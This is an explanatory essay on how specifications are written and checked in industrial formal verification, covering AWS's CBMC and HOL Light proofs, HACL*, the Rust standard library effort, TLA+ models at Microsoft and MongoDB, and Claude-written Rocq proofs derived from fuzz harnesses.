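The team had begun by taking existing unit tests and replacing the fixed values with unspecified ones. This was difficult because the fields of a list depend on each other. For example, a list with 40 bytes of memory can't hold eleven 4-byte numbers. So for each data structure the team wrote a C function that checks whether the fields are consistent, and the harnesses call it.

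### Contracts from the library's own developers

The verification team started with the simplest validity function it could think of and refined it until the library's developers accepted it and all the existing tests passed. The developers argued at length over one condition for lists, which was whether the pointer of an empty list had to be null (pointing to nothing) or could have any value. They had written the library together without noticing this disagreement, or at least without settling it.

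Chong and colleagues argue that developers have to take part in this work because they rarely write down their mental models of why the code is correct. The team therefore wrote the contracts in C and put them in the library's code, where they also run as ordinary checks during testing.

The developers at first asked for help with contracts for new features, then increasingly wrote their own. By August 2019 they had added 89. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that more than 20 developers in three AWS teams have written more than 800 proofs of memory safety. This is better evidence than the S3 project that ordinary developers can do such work, but these developers had an easier task because they worked in their usual language and proved the same property for every function.

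The proofs exposed 83 issues in AWS C Common. In 57 of them, the code could dereference a null pointer. Chong and colleagues rated only two issues, both integer overflows, as highly severe. On a 32-bit machine, for example, a list of 1,073,741,825 four-byte numbers needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but 32-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 4,294,967,296, so a library that didn't check for overflow would allocate only 4 bytes. The verification team wrote a fix for every issue and proved each one correct, and the developers accepted them all.

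The team also became faster. One new member proved 1,500 lines of an operating system in a month, whereas two years earlier an expert had needed two months for 700 lines of firmware. (The code was different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

### `len` in place of `capacity`

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the Technion later spent a year moving the AWS C Common proofs to other tools. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists six errors in the specifications and their supporting code, but only one in the library itself. The researchers were not sure that this error ever caused trouble in production.

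The most consequential error was in the validity function for byte buffers. A byte buffer has a pointer to some memory, a capacity (how many bytes the memory can hold) and a length (how many are in use). The function required `len` bytes of usable memory when it should have required `capacity` bytes.

A buffer with a capacity of 10, a length of 0 and a null pointer has no memory, but the faulty function accepts it because zero bytes in use require no memory. Code that relied on the buffer's capacity could then try to write up to ten bytes through the null pointer.

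The error had been there for at least two years. Ordinary tests could not find it, because a properly built buffer satisfies both the weaker condition and the correct one. AWS's proofs missed it because other assumptions in the harnesses guaranteed that the memory existed. Priya and colleagues found it largely by accident. They had assumed that a program's requests for memory always succeed, and their tool reported that some assertions could then never run. When they allowed requests to fail, a proof failed, and they traced the failure to the buffer. AWS corrected the function, reviewed all its CBMC proofs and found numerous other problems.

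Another harness, for a queue, was supposed to check an assertion whenever a number lay outside a certain range. Its author had written "and" instead of "or", so the number had to be both below and above the range, and the assertion never ran. CBMC's coverage report showed this, but apparently nobody noticed.

The harness for a function that multiplies two numbers and reports any overflow mistakenly tested whether *adding* the numbers would overflow. To save computing time, its author had restricted one number to either 0 or the largest possible value, and the wrong test happens to work for those two values. It fails if both numbers are 2⁴⁰, because their product is too large for 64 bits but their sum is not. AWS corrected the test. However, the library substitutes CBMC's own multiplication when compiled for CBMC, so according to Priya and colleagues the proof still checked none of the code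 that customers run.

Anyone who looked closely at the right line could have spotted these simple mistakes. Developers had reviewed the harnesses, but reviewers have little reason to look again once a proof passes. The tool Priya and colleagues used warns about assertions that can never run, which catches the faulty "and" but not a condition that is too weak.

### A MUST sentence and its contract

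An encryption library can be memory-safe and still encrypt the wrong thing. To get the encryption right, the developers of the AWS Encryption SDK, which applications use to encrypt their data, work from a specification in English. AWS publishes it to keep versions of the SDK in different programming languages consistent.

In interviews with Mugnier and colleagues, two cryptography engineers explained how they turn such a document into Dafny contracts. They write each requirement with the keywords of internet standards, such as MUST for an obligation and MAY for an option. They avoid pseudo-code because one of them finds it shapes his idea of the implementation too early. A tool called Duvet copies each requirement into the relevant part of the code as a comment, and a developer writes the contract underneath.

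Their example concerns data keys. The SDK encrypts an application's data with a data key, then asks AWS's key service to encrypt that key. This is a simplified version:

```
// If the input contains a plaintext data key,
// OnEncrypt MUST attempt to encrypt it.
ensures input.dataKey.Some? ==>
  && IsValidPlaintext(input.dataKey.value)
  && |client.History.Encrypt| > 0
```

If the input contains a data key, the contract requires that the key have a valid form and that the record of calls to the key service include at least one encryption request.

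The translation isn't exact. The sentence requires an attempt to encrypt this particular key, but a request to encrypt a different key would also satisfy these lines. The engineers' full contract may well rule that out. Mugnier and colleagues paraphrase the contract as requiring the encryption to succeed, although both the sentence and the contract require only an attempt. Duvet keeps the two versions side by side, which makes such differences easier to notice, but a person still has to compare them.

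One of the engineers called the process highly effective because it gives whoever writes the design some evidence that the programmer followed it. Mugnier and colleagues add that it takes a lot of work to set up and maintain because it adds another layer of translation. When a requirement changes, someone has to update the English, the contract, the code and usually the proof.

The same two engineers don't write contracts for functions that are simple or well tested. One of them said that for most code a dozen tests would cover every interesting path. Readers of the finished library therefore can't assume that there is a proof for every MUST.

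### One equation, and 94% more signatures

In arithmetic, the central requirement can be a single equation. AWS's s2n-bignum library contains the operations on very large numbers that encryption depends on, written in assembly language for speed. AWS proves them correct in HOL Light, a proof assistant written by John Harrison, who works on the project. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* gives the specification of a function that multiplies two 256-bit numbers. In words:

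- **Before:** the function's machine code is in memory, and the locations *x* and *y* hold the numbers *a* and *b*.
- **After:** the location *z* holds *a* × *b*.
- **Changes:** the function has altered nothing except the 512 bits at *z* and the registers that any function may alter.

Only the middle line comes from mathematics. A function could compute the right product and still overwrite the caller's other data, so somebody who understands how programs share a processor has to write the other lines.

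The equation doesn't depend on how the function multiplies, so AWS could change the method. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, involves multiplying large numbers many times. On Amazon's Graviton2 processor, a multiplication takes about ten times as much processor time as an addition. The team therefore used Karatsuba's algorithm, which replaces some multiplications with additions.

Multiplying 34 by 12 in the usual way takes four small multiplications. Karatsuba's algorithm takes three: 3 × 1 = 3, 4 × 2 = 8, and (3 + 4) × (1 + 2) = 21. Subtracting the first two results from the last gives 10, so the answer is 3 hundreds, 10 tens and 8 ones, or 408. The algorithm avoids more multiplications as the numbers get larger. The team also rearranged the code so that different parts of the processor could work at the same time.

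| RSA key size | Signatures per second before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits | 299 | 541 | 81% |
| 3,072 bits | 95 | 127 | 33.5% |
| 4,096 bits | 42 | 81 | 94.2% |

(The team did not use Karatsuba's algorithm for 3,072-bit keys, which probably explains much of the smaller gain.)

A program called SLOTHY found an even faster order for the instructions, improving 2,048- and 4,096-bit signatures by 95 to 120%. The team had trouble verifying SLOTHY's output and left that version out of AWS's encryption library. The proofs let AWS deploy complicated code with confidence, but the need for proof also kept out faster code that may have been correct.

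The proofs assume that the processor behaves like the team's model of it, which the team checked extensively against real hardware. The proofs do not cover timing. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes, so the programmers avoid instructions whose timing varies and test for leaks separately. Slides by AWS (2024) on similar proofs for two other algorithms also list "Specification is correct" among the main assumptions.

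Complete encryption algorithms need longer specifications than multiplication does. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* follows a published IEEE standard for encrypting stored data. The input can be from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes long, and special rules apply when the last block isn't full.

In his slides, Harrison (2025) compares this work with his earlier verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel. Both times he started "largely ignorant about the subject matter", and much of what he needed to know was folklore that he couldn't find in textbooks. He adds, "At least we have precise specifications . . . more or less". A proof expert who has a published standard can begin without being an expert on the subject, though "more or less" suggests Harrison still had gaps to fill.

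### From published standards to F*

Microsoft's best-known verified libraries came from a research project. *Project Everest* (2025), a retrospective by the project's team, says Microsoft Research began it in 2016 with INRIA, a French research institute, and Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted verified software that could directly replace the code behind HTTPS, which protects web traffic. The results include HACL*, a library of encryption algorithms, and EverCrypt, which offers verified code in both C and assembly language. An earlier Microsoft article, also titled *Project Everest*, puts EverCrypt at 23,000 lines of C and 18,000 of assembly.

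The programmers wrote HACL* in F*, a language for writing programs and proofs together, and proved that each algorithm gives the results its specification requires. A tool then removes the proofs and translates the rest into C. *PARseL* (2023), a study of a security system that uses HACL*, describes the library's specifications as simple and derived from published standards.

Researchers and PhD students wrote the code over many years, according to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* by Cryspen, a company where Everest researcher Karthikeyan Bhargavan works. The same people presumably wrote most of the specifications too.

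A person has to compare each F* specification with its standard. This is easier if the specification is short and resembles the standard, and *The Last Mile* (2019) calls HACL*'s specification "readable". Standards also tend to come with test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. If a specification can run, its author can test it on these vectors, which catch gross errors but cover only a few inputs.

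In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan estimates that each verified component of this kind takes many years of PhD students' work, and that 90% of the time goes into proving memory safety for C and assembly. The remaining 10% covers everything else, including the specification. This is a reason to work in Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors without a proof.

HACL* code now runs in the Firefox browser and in WireGuard, which creates private network connections. Mbed TLS, an encryption library for small devices, includes Project Everest's verified code for agreeing on a key over a public network. Cryspen acknowledges that HACL* has had several bugs in nine years of use.

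### Errors that a public standard did not prevent

In 2024 the US standards institute NIST published a standard for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Amazon and Cryspen both have verified implementations, and Cryspen's is in a library called libcrux. Everyone who specifies ML-KEM can start from the public NIST standard.

Symbolic Software (2026), a security firm, reported three bugs in the verified part of libcrux. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, and the third was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. The mistakes are real, but the firm was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time and had a strong motive to find them, which is probably why it checked the specification so closely.

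In *Verification Theatre*, Nadim Kobeissi (2026) of the same firm describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in code that nobody had verified. One of the nine was a missing check that is mandatory when two parties use the X25519 algorithm to agree on a key. Another made messages fail to decrypt in the Signal messaging app.

The missing check differs from an error in the specification because the requirement was public and clear but applied to code outside the boundary of the proof. A standard describes an algorithm and usually includes instructions for using it safely, but it can't determine which parts of a library a company should verify or ensure that users understand where the verified part ends.

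### Prize money for Rust contracts

Rust's standard library is not based on a standard of this kind. *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, the website of a project to verify the library, lists "Lack of a specification" first among the difficulties.

Rust programmers can mark code as `unsafe` to do things the compiler can't check. The standard library has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 that use unsafe code internally. By convention, a comment beginning with "SAFETY" explains in English what has to be true for such code to be safe, so these comments are already a rough specification.

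AWS and the Rust Foundation, a non-profit organisation, launched the project in November 2024 as a contest open to anyone. Each challenge lists functions to verify and the criteria for success. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (Le Blanc and Lam, 2025) reports prizes of $5,000 to $25,000. By October 2025 participants had completed nine of the 27 challenges. Groups at Carnegie Mellon completed three of the nine, and Bart Jacobs, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, completed two. Amazon had proposed 24 of the 27, and its staff did almost all the reviewing.

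The challenges mostly concern safety. Le Blanc and Lam, who completed one, explain that Rust has a list of everything that counts as undefined behaviour (an operation after which the program may do anything). There is no comparable agreement about how much of a function's behaviour a specification should cover. As with AWS C Common, the general rule comes from the language, and whoever writes the contract has to work out what each function requires of its callers.

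In their first sixteen months, contributors wrote 725 harnesses for Kani, AWS's model checker for Rust, and 694 of these had contracts. But *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of new contracts levelled off around October 2025, when most of the library was still untouched. AWS then built Autoharness, which writes harnesses automatically and calls each function with every possible input.

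| | Functions |
|---|---|
| In the library | 33,955 |
| With an automatic harness | 16,748 |
| Passed with an automatic harness | 11,970 |
| Passed against a contract, automatic and manual harnesses combined | 989 |

Autoharness can write the harness but can't determine which inputs are valid, so someone has to write those rules down first. Rust's `Duration` type, for example, stores a length of time as seconds and nanoseconds, and the nanoseconds must stay below one billion. The compiler doesn't enforce this, so Autoharness may test a value of two billion and report a failure that no correct program could cause.

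A pass can be just as hard to interpret. Autoharness found no fault with 622 unsafe functions that had no contract. They may be safe for every input, or they may break rules that Kani doesn't check. Cook and colleagues say people or other tools have to work out which.

Some requirements are hard to express in a contract. One Rust function takes a memory address and a length and returns a reference to the data there. If the address is unsuitable, the program has undefined behaviour as soon as the function creates the reference, so a postcondition comes too late. A precondition can rule out bad addresses here, but it is much harder to write when safety depends on something the function calculates as it runs.

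The project has found no previously unknown memory vulnerability in the library. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that Rust's existing tests work well, which is plausible, although the hardest parts remain unverified. Nobody has completed either challenge about data shared between threads, and Autoharness has to skip more than 9,600 functions that work with many types of data. Contributors did find functions that should have been marked `unsafe`, documentation errors, and incorrect SAFETY comments.

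AWS has also experimented with AI models that translate SAFETY comments into contracts. Cook and colleagues call the work preliminary and say people must review each contract before the project accepts it. Reviewers will need to check the comments as well as the translations, because an accurate translation of a wrong comment gives a wrong contract.

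## TLA+ at Microsoft and MongoDB: specifying systems that already run

Engineers at Microsoft and MongoDB have modelled finished distributed systems in TLA+, sometimes years after customers started using them. Their task is similar to that of contributors to the Rust project, who have to work out what finished code requires from its comments, its behaviour and the rules of the language. A model of finished code is most useful if it matches the code, and the engineers spent much of their effort checking whether theirs did.

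### Microsoft's first models

In 2003 Lamport, then at a Microsoft research lab, wanted the company's product teams to use TLA+. Friedrich Vogt, who was spending part of a sabbatical at the lab, had contacts who put the two of them in touch with Jim Johnson and Dave Langworthy, who worked on web protocols. Johnson suggested they specify a protocol that lets several web services complete a transaction together or not at all. Lamport and Vogt wrote the specification part-time over a couple of months, and Johnson and Langworthy gave them a lot of help in understanding the protocol. Their paper, *Formal Specification of a Web Services Protocol* (Johnson, Langworthy and colleagues, 2004), was meant to introduce the method to others working on web services. Johnson and colleagues report that this modest effort revealed oversights, which led to changes in the protocol.

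Langworthy had never come across formal methods before, but went on to write specifications by himself. The TLA+ Conf 2019 programme lists his keynote, "TLA+ at Microsoft: 16 Years in Production".

Lamport also reproduces an account by Chuck Thacker, who worked on the Xbox 360 games console. While modelling the rules that keep the console's memory consistent, Thacker and an intern found a subtle bug. They reported it to IBM, which supplied the chips, and IBM replied that the bug was impossible. A couple of weeks later IBM agreed that the bug was real and that its own tests would have missed it. Thacker thought the chips would have frozen after about four hours of use, and that Microsoft would almost certainly have missed its Christmas launch.

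Microsoft's use of TLA+ increased around 2015, especially in Azure, its cloud service. Cheng Huang, an engineering manager there, describes a lock-free data structure that his team trusted after careful review and many days of stress testing. The team modelled it only to practise PlusCal, and the model checker found a safety violation. The team later gave significant credit to job candidates who knew TLA+. Most of these Azure accounts come from managers and do not name the people who wrote the models.

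### What customers can see in Cosmos DB

Azure Cosmos DB is a database that keeps copies of its data on many servers, often in several parts of the world. Customers choose among five consistency levels, which determine how out of date or out of order the data they read may be. The stronger levels are more predictable but slower.

The Cosmos DB team had already published TLA+ models, but these did not cover data loss or the weaker kinds of read. *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) describes a model of what a customer may see, whatever happens inside the database. Finn Hackett was a researcher at the University of British Columbia, Markus Kuppe worked at Microsoft Research, and Joshua Rowe was a principal engineer on Cosmos DB. Hackett and Kuppe based the model on the public documentation, then asked Rowe for corrections and revised it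 until he had no more. The work took two person-months and did not involve reading the database's code.

The model has 390 lines, including comments, and leaves out individual servers and regions. It consists mainly of one ordered list of writes with two markers. Every write up to the first marker has reached every copy of the data. Every write up to the second has reached a majority of the copies, so a failure can't erase it.

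Rowe's knowledge was essential. An early draft treated the strongest kind of write as a single step, but he explained that customers reading at a weaker level can see such a write before it has finished. Rewriting the model took two or three days. The model also produced results so odd that the modellers suspected a mistake, but Rowe confirmed that the real database could produce them too. Nothing compares the model with the running database, so only another human reviewer could find an error that Rowe missed.

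The model also exposed a mistake in the documentation. Microsoft had said that at a level called consistent prefix, a customer who writes A, then B, then C could never read B before A. Suppose there are five copies of the data and each write needs to reach three:

1. The customer writes A, which reaches copies 1, 2 and 3.
2. The customer writes B, which reaches copies 1, 4 and 5.
3. The first read goes to copy 5 and returns B.
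4. The second read goes to copy 2, which hasn't received B yet, and returns A.

For single reads and writes, this level therefore guaranteed no more than eventual consistency, the weakest level. Microsoft rewrote the description. Hackett and colleagues also questioned 13 statements about how guarantees depend on the customer's region, 12 of which relied on a difference between these two levels. Microsoft kept them, because the levels do differ for transactions, which the model had left out.

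### A 28-day outage explained in a day

The project began with an outage in another Azure service that relied on Cosmos DB. A dispatcher program saved a job's details in the database and put the job's name in a queue. A worker program then took the name from the queue and looked up the details, but sometimes the database had no record of them. The problem had been in production for 26 days when a customer found it, and it affected thousands of subscriptions.

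The original incident report attributed the incident to a change in timing, and the engineers undid the performance improvements that had caused it. Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2023), in *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+*, describe a deeper cause. The service used session consistency, under which a program is sure to see an earlier write only if it presents a token from the same session. The dispatcher and the worker had separate tokens, so the worker had never been guaranteed to find the job. Before the performance improvements, the service had run slowly enough for the database to copy the data in time.

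The modellers already had the Cosmos DB model, so they reproduced the failure in about one person-day. They then changed the dispatcher to send its token along with the job's name, and the model checker found no more failures. The person who wrote the original incident report agreed that the explanation made sense. Hackett and colleagues do not say whether Azure adopted the change, but they report that the service's owners had begun a redesign that would take years.

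### A consensus protocol in existing C++

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is Microsoft's platform for cloud applications whose users don't want to trust the people running the servers. Its servers agree on the order of transactions using a protocol based on Raft. They elect a leader, which sends each new entry to the others. The CCF team had changed Raft heavily, and nobody had proved the modified protocol correct. By the time of *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024), the platform had 63,000 lines of C++, and developers were merging an average of 16 changes a week.

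The team adapted an existing TLA+ model of Raft. But different people worked on the model and the code, and they understood the protocol differently. The team corrected errors that existed only in the model, while the code contained bugs that the model could not show. In spring 2023, the team began using logs to compare the two systematically.

### Checking a log against a model

AWS's PObserve takes the same general approach, checking logs against P models. A small example based on MongoDB's experience shows how this approach works and where it gets difficult.

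Suppose three servers follow a model with two kinds of step. In an election, one server becomes leader and all the others become followers at the same moment. In a write, the leader adds an entry to its list. To check the real software, engineers do the following:

1. They add a logging statement wherever the code changes a server's role or accepts a write.
2. They run a test and merge the three servers' logs in order of time.
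3. They start from a known state and apply each log line in turn, which gives a sequence of states.
4. They ask the model checker whether the model allows each change from one state to the next.

| Log line | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | leader | follower | follower |
| Server 2 became leader | leader | leader | follower |
| Server 1 became follower | follower | leader | follower |

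The check fails at the second row because no step in the model produces two leaders. The software is still behaving correctly, since Raft lets an old leader continue briefly until it is notified of its replacement. The log records this handover as two events, while the model represents it as one.

The engineers could treat "Server 2 became leader" as the whole election and ignore the next line, and the log would then pass. But if server 1 accepted a write between the two events, the check would fail again, because server 1 would already be a follower in the model. Raft allows that write and later discards it. A better solution is to model the handover in more detail, but this gives the model checker more states to explore.

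The opposite mismatch also occurs, for example when a single message notifies a CCF server of a new leader and gives it new entries to add. The code handles both at once and writes one log line, but the model had two steps, so Howard and colleagues allowed the checker to combine them. Lost messages leave no log line, so they also allowed the checker to treat messages as lost before any step.

A log passes if the checker can fill these gaps in at least one way that the model allows. The more the checker may fill in, the more likely faulty code is to pass.

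### Six bugs in CCF

Adding the logging took about a day, because CCF already had a test program that ran the consensus code on its own, one step at a time and with a single clock. Getting most of the logs to pass took two engineer-months, spread over four months. Much of that time went into working out whether each mismatch came from the model, the code or both. The team also had to add features to the TLA+ model checker, one of which cut the time to check a log from about an hour to less than a second.

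| Bug in the code | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Votes counted wrongly while the set of servers was changing | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could commit an earlier leader's entries without a required check | Comparing the code with the model |
| A leader could commit entries wrongly after a follower refused a message | A log mismatch, then random exploration of the model |
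| A follower could delete committed entries | A log mismatch in existing tests |
| A follower could confirm entries it had not properly compared with the leader's | Log checking during work on the previous bug |
| A departing server could stop taking part too early | Making the model and tests more realistic, then random exploration |

The voting bug came from how CCF counted votes while its group of servers was changing. Suppose operators want to replace servers 1, 2 and 3 with 3, 4 and 5. During the change, a new leader should need a majority of each group, but CCF counted votes across all five servers together. Server 3 could win with votes from 3, 4 and 5, although it had only one vote from the old group. Meanwhile, server 1 might not have heard about the change and could win with votes from 1 and 2. The system would then have two leaders for the same period, which the protocol must never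 allow. CCF's operators had avoided the problem by luck, because they added and removed servers one at a time.

The third bug in the table shows why it can help to copy a flaw into the model. Each leader records how much of its list every follower has. In the model, a refusal from a follower left that record unchanged, but the logs showed that the code could lower it. The team changed one line of the model to match, and the tool then found a 34-state sequence that broke a central safety property. A new test confirmed the bug in the real code.

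The team's first fix for the second bug passed human review and every test, and went into the product. Months later, while making the model match the code more closely, the team discovered that the fix could violate safety. Howard and colleagues attribute the lack of harm in production to chance.

### Who maintains the CCF models

Microsoft's engineers could attend a recurring two-day TLA+ workshop, and Howard and colleagues say the shared vocabulary it gave them was invaluable in discussing mismatches. The model checks and log checks now run automatically with CCF's other tests. Once the team trusted the consensus model, they began changing it before changing the code. They used it, for example, to add a message that a departing leader sends to nominate its successor.

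The team's second model describes what CCF's customers can observe. Connecting it to the code took about one engineer-week, and CCF's own experts, rather than the formal-methods specialist, did almost all of the work. This is good evidence that engineers can take over the method once someone has set it up. But this model was simpler than the first, the tools were ready, and the engineers had been through the process once before. Howard and colleagues do not report how many CCF contributors have edited the models.

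### MongoDB's two attempts

MongoDB has used TLA+ since at least 2015, according to an updated version of Lamport's page. In *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (2020), Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer describe two attempts to connect models with code.

| | Checking the server's logs | Generating tests for mobile sync |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | Replication, tens of thousands of lines | Rules for merging list edits, about 1,000 lines |
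| Model | 345 lines, 252 of them new or changed | 795 lines, copied by hand from the C++ |
| Effort | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Result | One of five handwritten tests passed | 4,913 tests, covering every branch |

Jesse Jiryu Davis and Judah Schvimer worked on the MongoDB server and chose an existing model of how its machines learn which writes are safely stored. They needed about a month to work out how to log the necessary data, because the server does many things at once and protects its data with locks. Taking the locks in the wrong order could freeze the server, and releasing one too soon could let other machines see a change before the log recorded it.

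The logs then failed to match the model. The model had only one leader at a time, as in the example above, and it described correct behaviour that the server did not yet have. The server counted new machines towards a majority while they were still copying their initial data, which MongoDB already knew was wrong and planned to fix. Because of this, one log broke the model's rules after four steps, leaving 2,683 steps unchecked. Adding detail to the model increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes. Davis and Schvimer stopped after deciding that the next model would take almost as much work as the first.

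Max Hirschhorn worked in the opposite direction and generated tests from a model. MongoDB's mobile database let people edit the same list while offline and merged their changes later. If the list is 1, 2, 3, one person might change the 3 to a 4 while another deletes the 2, and both should end up with 1, 4. MongoDB was rewriting its server in Go while the phones still ran C++, so the two versions had to merge changes identically.

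Hirschhorn translated the C++ rules into TLA+ and had the model checker list every outcome for three users each making one change to a three-item list. A program turned these outcomes into tests. The 36 existing handwritten tests had covered 21% of the branches in the rules, and about eight million random runs had covered 92%.

The model checker crashed on one combination, when one user swapped two items and another moved an item. The C++ code had the same bug and would run forever. The checker found the bug because Hirschhorn had copied it faithfully into the model. Copying the code would not have exposed a rule that gave every user the same wrong list, because the model's main requirement was only that everyone end up with the same data. As Davis and colleagues point out, rules that always emptied the list would satisfy that requirement.

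### Why CCF succeeded where MongoDB's server did not

The two log-checking projects took a similar amount of work, excluding the earlier work on CCF's model. But CCF's consensus code has only 2,174 lines, and its engineers could test it separately from the rest of the system, while MongoDB's engineers logged the whole server. Davis and colleagues suggest testing separate modules instead, which is close to what CCF's engineers did.

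Howard and colleagues blame MongoDB's difficulties on its failure to let the model checker infer missing information and combine steps. That criticism is a little unfair, because Kuppe and others added much of the support for this later. Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, says he and Schvimer knew they could leave some values out of the logs but worried that the check would then miss bugs. He now recommends logging events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, and correcting disagreements between the model and the code immediately. (He also recalls that the logs "never matched" the model, although the 2020 paper reports one test that passed.)

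MongoDB has since withdrawn the mobile product, but it still generates tests from models. Its engineers wrote a two-part model of transactions across several groups of servers, a feature MongoDB had offered since 2019. One part describes only what the transaction protocol needs from the storage software on each machine. *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports that MongoDB generated 87,143 tests from that part and ran them in about 40 minutes. The tests cover every state of a model with two keys and two transactions. MongoDB has also sponsored Hackett, the researcher from the Cosmos DB project, to continue work on log checking.

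### Before the code or after it

Engineers on one Azure database, RingMaster, have used TLA+ both ways. In 2017 Andrew Helwer, who had taught himself TLA+ from Lamport's book during a company hackathon, had to make sure that only one RingMaster server at a time took a snapshot of the data. As he describes in *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023), he modelled his design before writing any code. The design let a newly elected leader that held permission to take a snapshot immediately give it to another server. The model checker found a 12-step sequence in which that leader failed, restarted and repeated an old instruction, so that two servers had permission at once. Helwer removed the feature. Writing the code then took a few days, and the whole project took less than a month.

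In the other case, RingMaster's tests failed occasionally, and engineers could not find the cause in the code. They wrote a TLA+ model of the intended behaviour, quickly found a flaw in the design and fixed the code.

Writing the specification before the code usually saves work. Helwer could fix his design by deleting a rule, while MongoDB had to withdraw an operation from an existing product. An engineer who specifies first can also organise the code to match the model and decide early what to log. Davis thinks MongoDB's server would have been much easier to check if its engineers had done this from the start.

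But a model written before the code describes only what its author expects the system to do. Helwer relied on strong assumptions about the existing software beneath his design and had no automatic check that his code followed the model. The CCF team could compare their model with running code, and they corrected both as a result. Their two months of work seem well worth it for a protocol that could lose customers' data, even though the system was already in use. MongoDB's decision to stop was reasonable for a large server with no core that could be modeled separately.

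AI models may reduce the effort of specifying existing code. Huang (2025), in *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling*, says an Azure Storage engineer wrote her first production specification in five hours with AI help, after preparing only by watching Lamport's training videos. His own first specification had taken a month, though the two may have differed greatly in difficulty. Azure Storage also had AI derive a model from its production code, and the model revealed that data could be lost when an old leader deletes something while a new leader is adding a reference to it. *Lamport Agent* (2025) describes a tool Huang has released for such work, using DeepSeek's file system as the example.

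Wayne, who teaches TLA+, experimented with AI help for less experienced authors and called it an "immense specification force multiplier" in his newsletter, Computer Things. But writing the model is only part of the work. At CCF, writing the 400 lines that connected the logs to the model was a minor task compared with finding out whether the model or the code was wrong in each mismatch.

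## Proofs by Claude for 123 open-source libraries: fuzz tests turned into specifications

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had written proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries, in a project Anthropic ran with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The specifications came mostly from the libraries' existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification used to be impractical for most real software because it took years of expert effort. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this work took a few weeks.

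Experts still designed the project. Anthropic's page has 15 authors, including Nickolai Zeldovich, known for his work on verified file systems at MIT, and Dino Distefano, who co-created the program analyser Infer.

### What a fuzz test already contains

A fuzzer runs other software on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether they make it crash. Google has run fuzzers on important open-source libraries since 2016 through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. A fuzzer produces bytes, but someone has to write a harness, the code that uses those bytes to call a particular library. One of the library's maintainers or an outside security researcher usually writes it.

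Suppose a library reads names from a file. The first byte of the file gives the length of the name, and the letters follow. A harness for it could be as short as this:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  char *name = read_name(data, size);
  free(name);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with one input after another. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. Checks added to the compiled program stop it if it accesses memory it shouldn't. If a file begins with the byte 200 but has only two more bytes, a `read_name` that doesn't check the length would read 198 bytes too many, and the fuzzer would soon find this bug.

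The harness doesn't define what the name should be, but it implies that `read_name` must handle any bytes, which is already a weak formal specification. Unlike AWS's engineers, who wrote their CBMC harnesses for proofs, the people who wrote these fuzzing harnesses only wanted better tests.

Fuzzing can check the requirement on only a tiny sample of inputs, because the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

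### From a test to a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem turned each harness into a statement about the compiled program. As EconoTimes describes it, the program must exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Ruling out crashes would not rule out every memory error, because a program can read past the end of a list without crashing if the neighbouring bytes also belong to the program.

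A proof for `read_name` would not go through the inputs one by one. Three cases cover them all:

1. The input is empty. The function must return before it reads the first byte.
2. The first byte is larger than the number of bytes after it. The function must refuse the input.
3. The first byte, *n*, is no larger than the number of bytes after it. The function copies the bytes at positions 1 to *n*, all of which are inside the input.

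The third case also needs a proof that the copy fits. C marks the end of text with an extra zero byte, so the function has to reserve *n* + 1 bytes. Suppose the programmer stored that total in a single byte, which can hold at most 255. The proof then works for every length except 255, so whoever is writing it can see which input triggers the bug. At that length, the total wraps around to 0 and the function reserves no memory for the 256 bytes it needs.

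Claude had to do this for machine instructions, where a single line of C may become several steps. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian technology news site, gives a typical size of 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines for each instruction. In all Claude wrote about 180 million lines, the figure in the headline of Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. (Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion without explaining the difference.)

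Claude wrote the 180 million lines of proof in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Like Lean, Rocq has a small kernel that checks every step, so a mistake in Claude's reasoning would make the check fail. Nobody therefore has to read the proofs, which would take nearly six years at a line a second, day and night.

### Who or what wrote each part

| Part | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|
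| Fuzz-test harness | Mostly the libraries' maintainers and other contributors, for random testing |
| Statement to prove | Automatic conversion of the harness |
| Machine model | Anthropic and Theorem |
| Proof | Claude |
| Check of the proof | Rocq's kernel |
| Bug fixes | Claude |

Neither OpenNET nor EconoTimes reports how much of the converter or the machine model Claude drafted. Authorship matters most for these parts because the kernel checks the proofs but takes the definitions as given.

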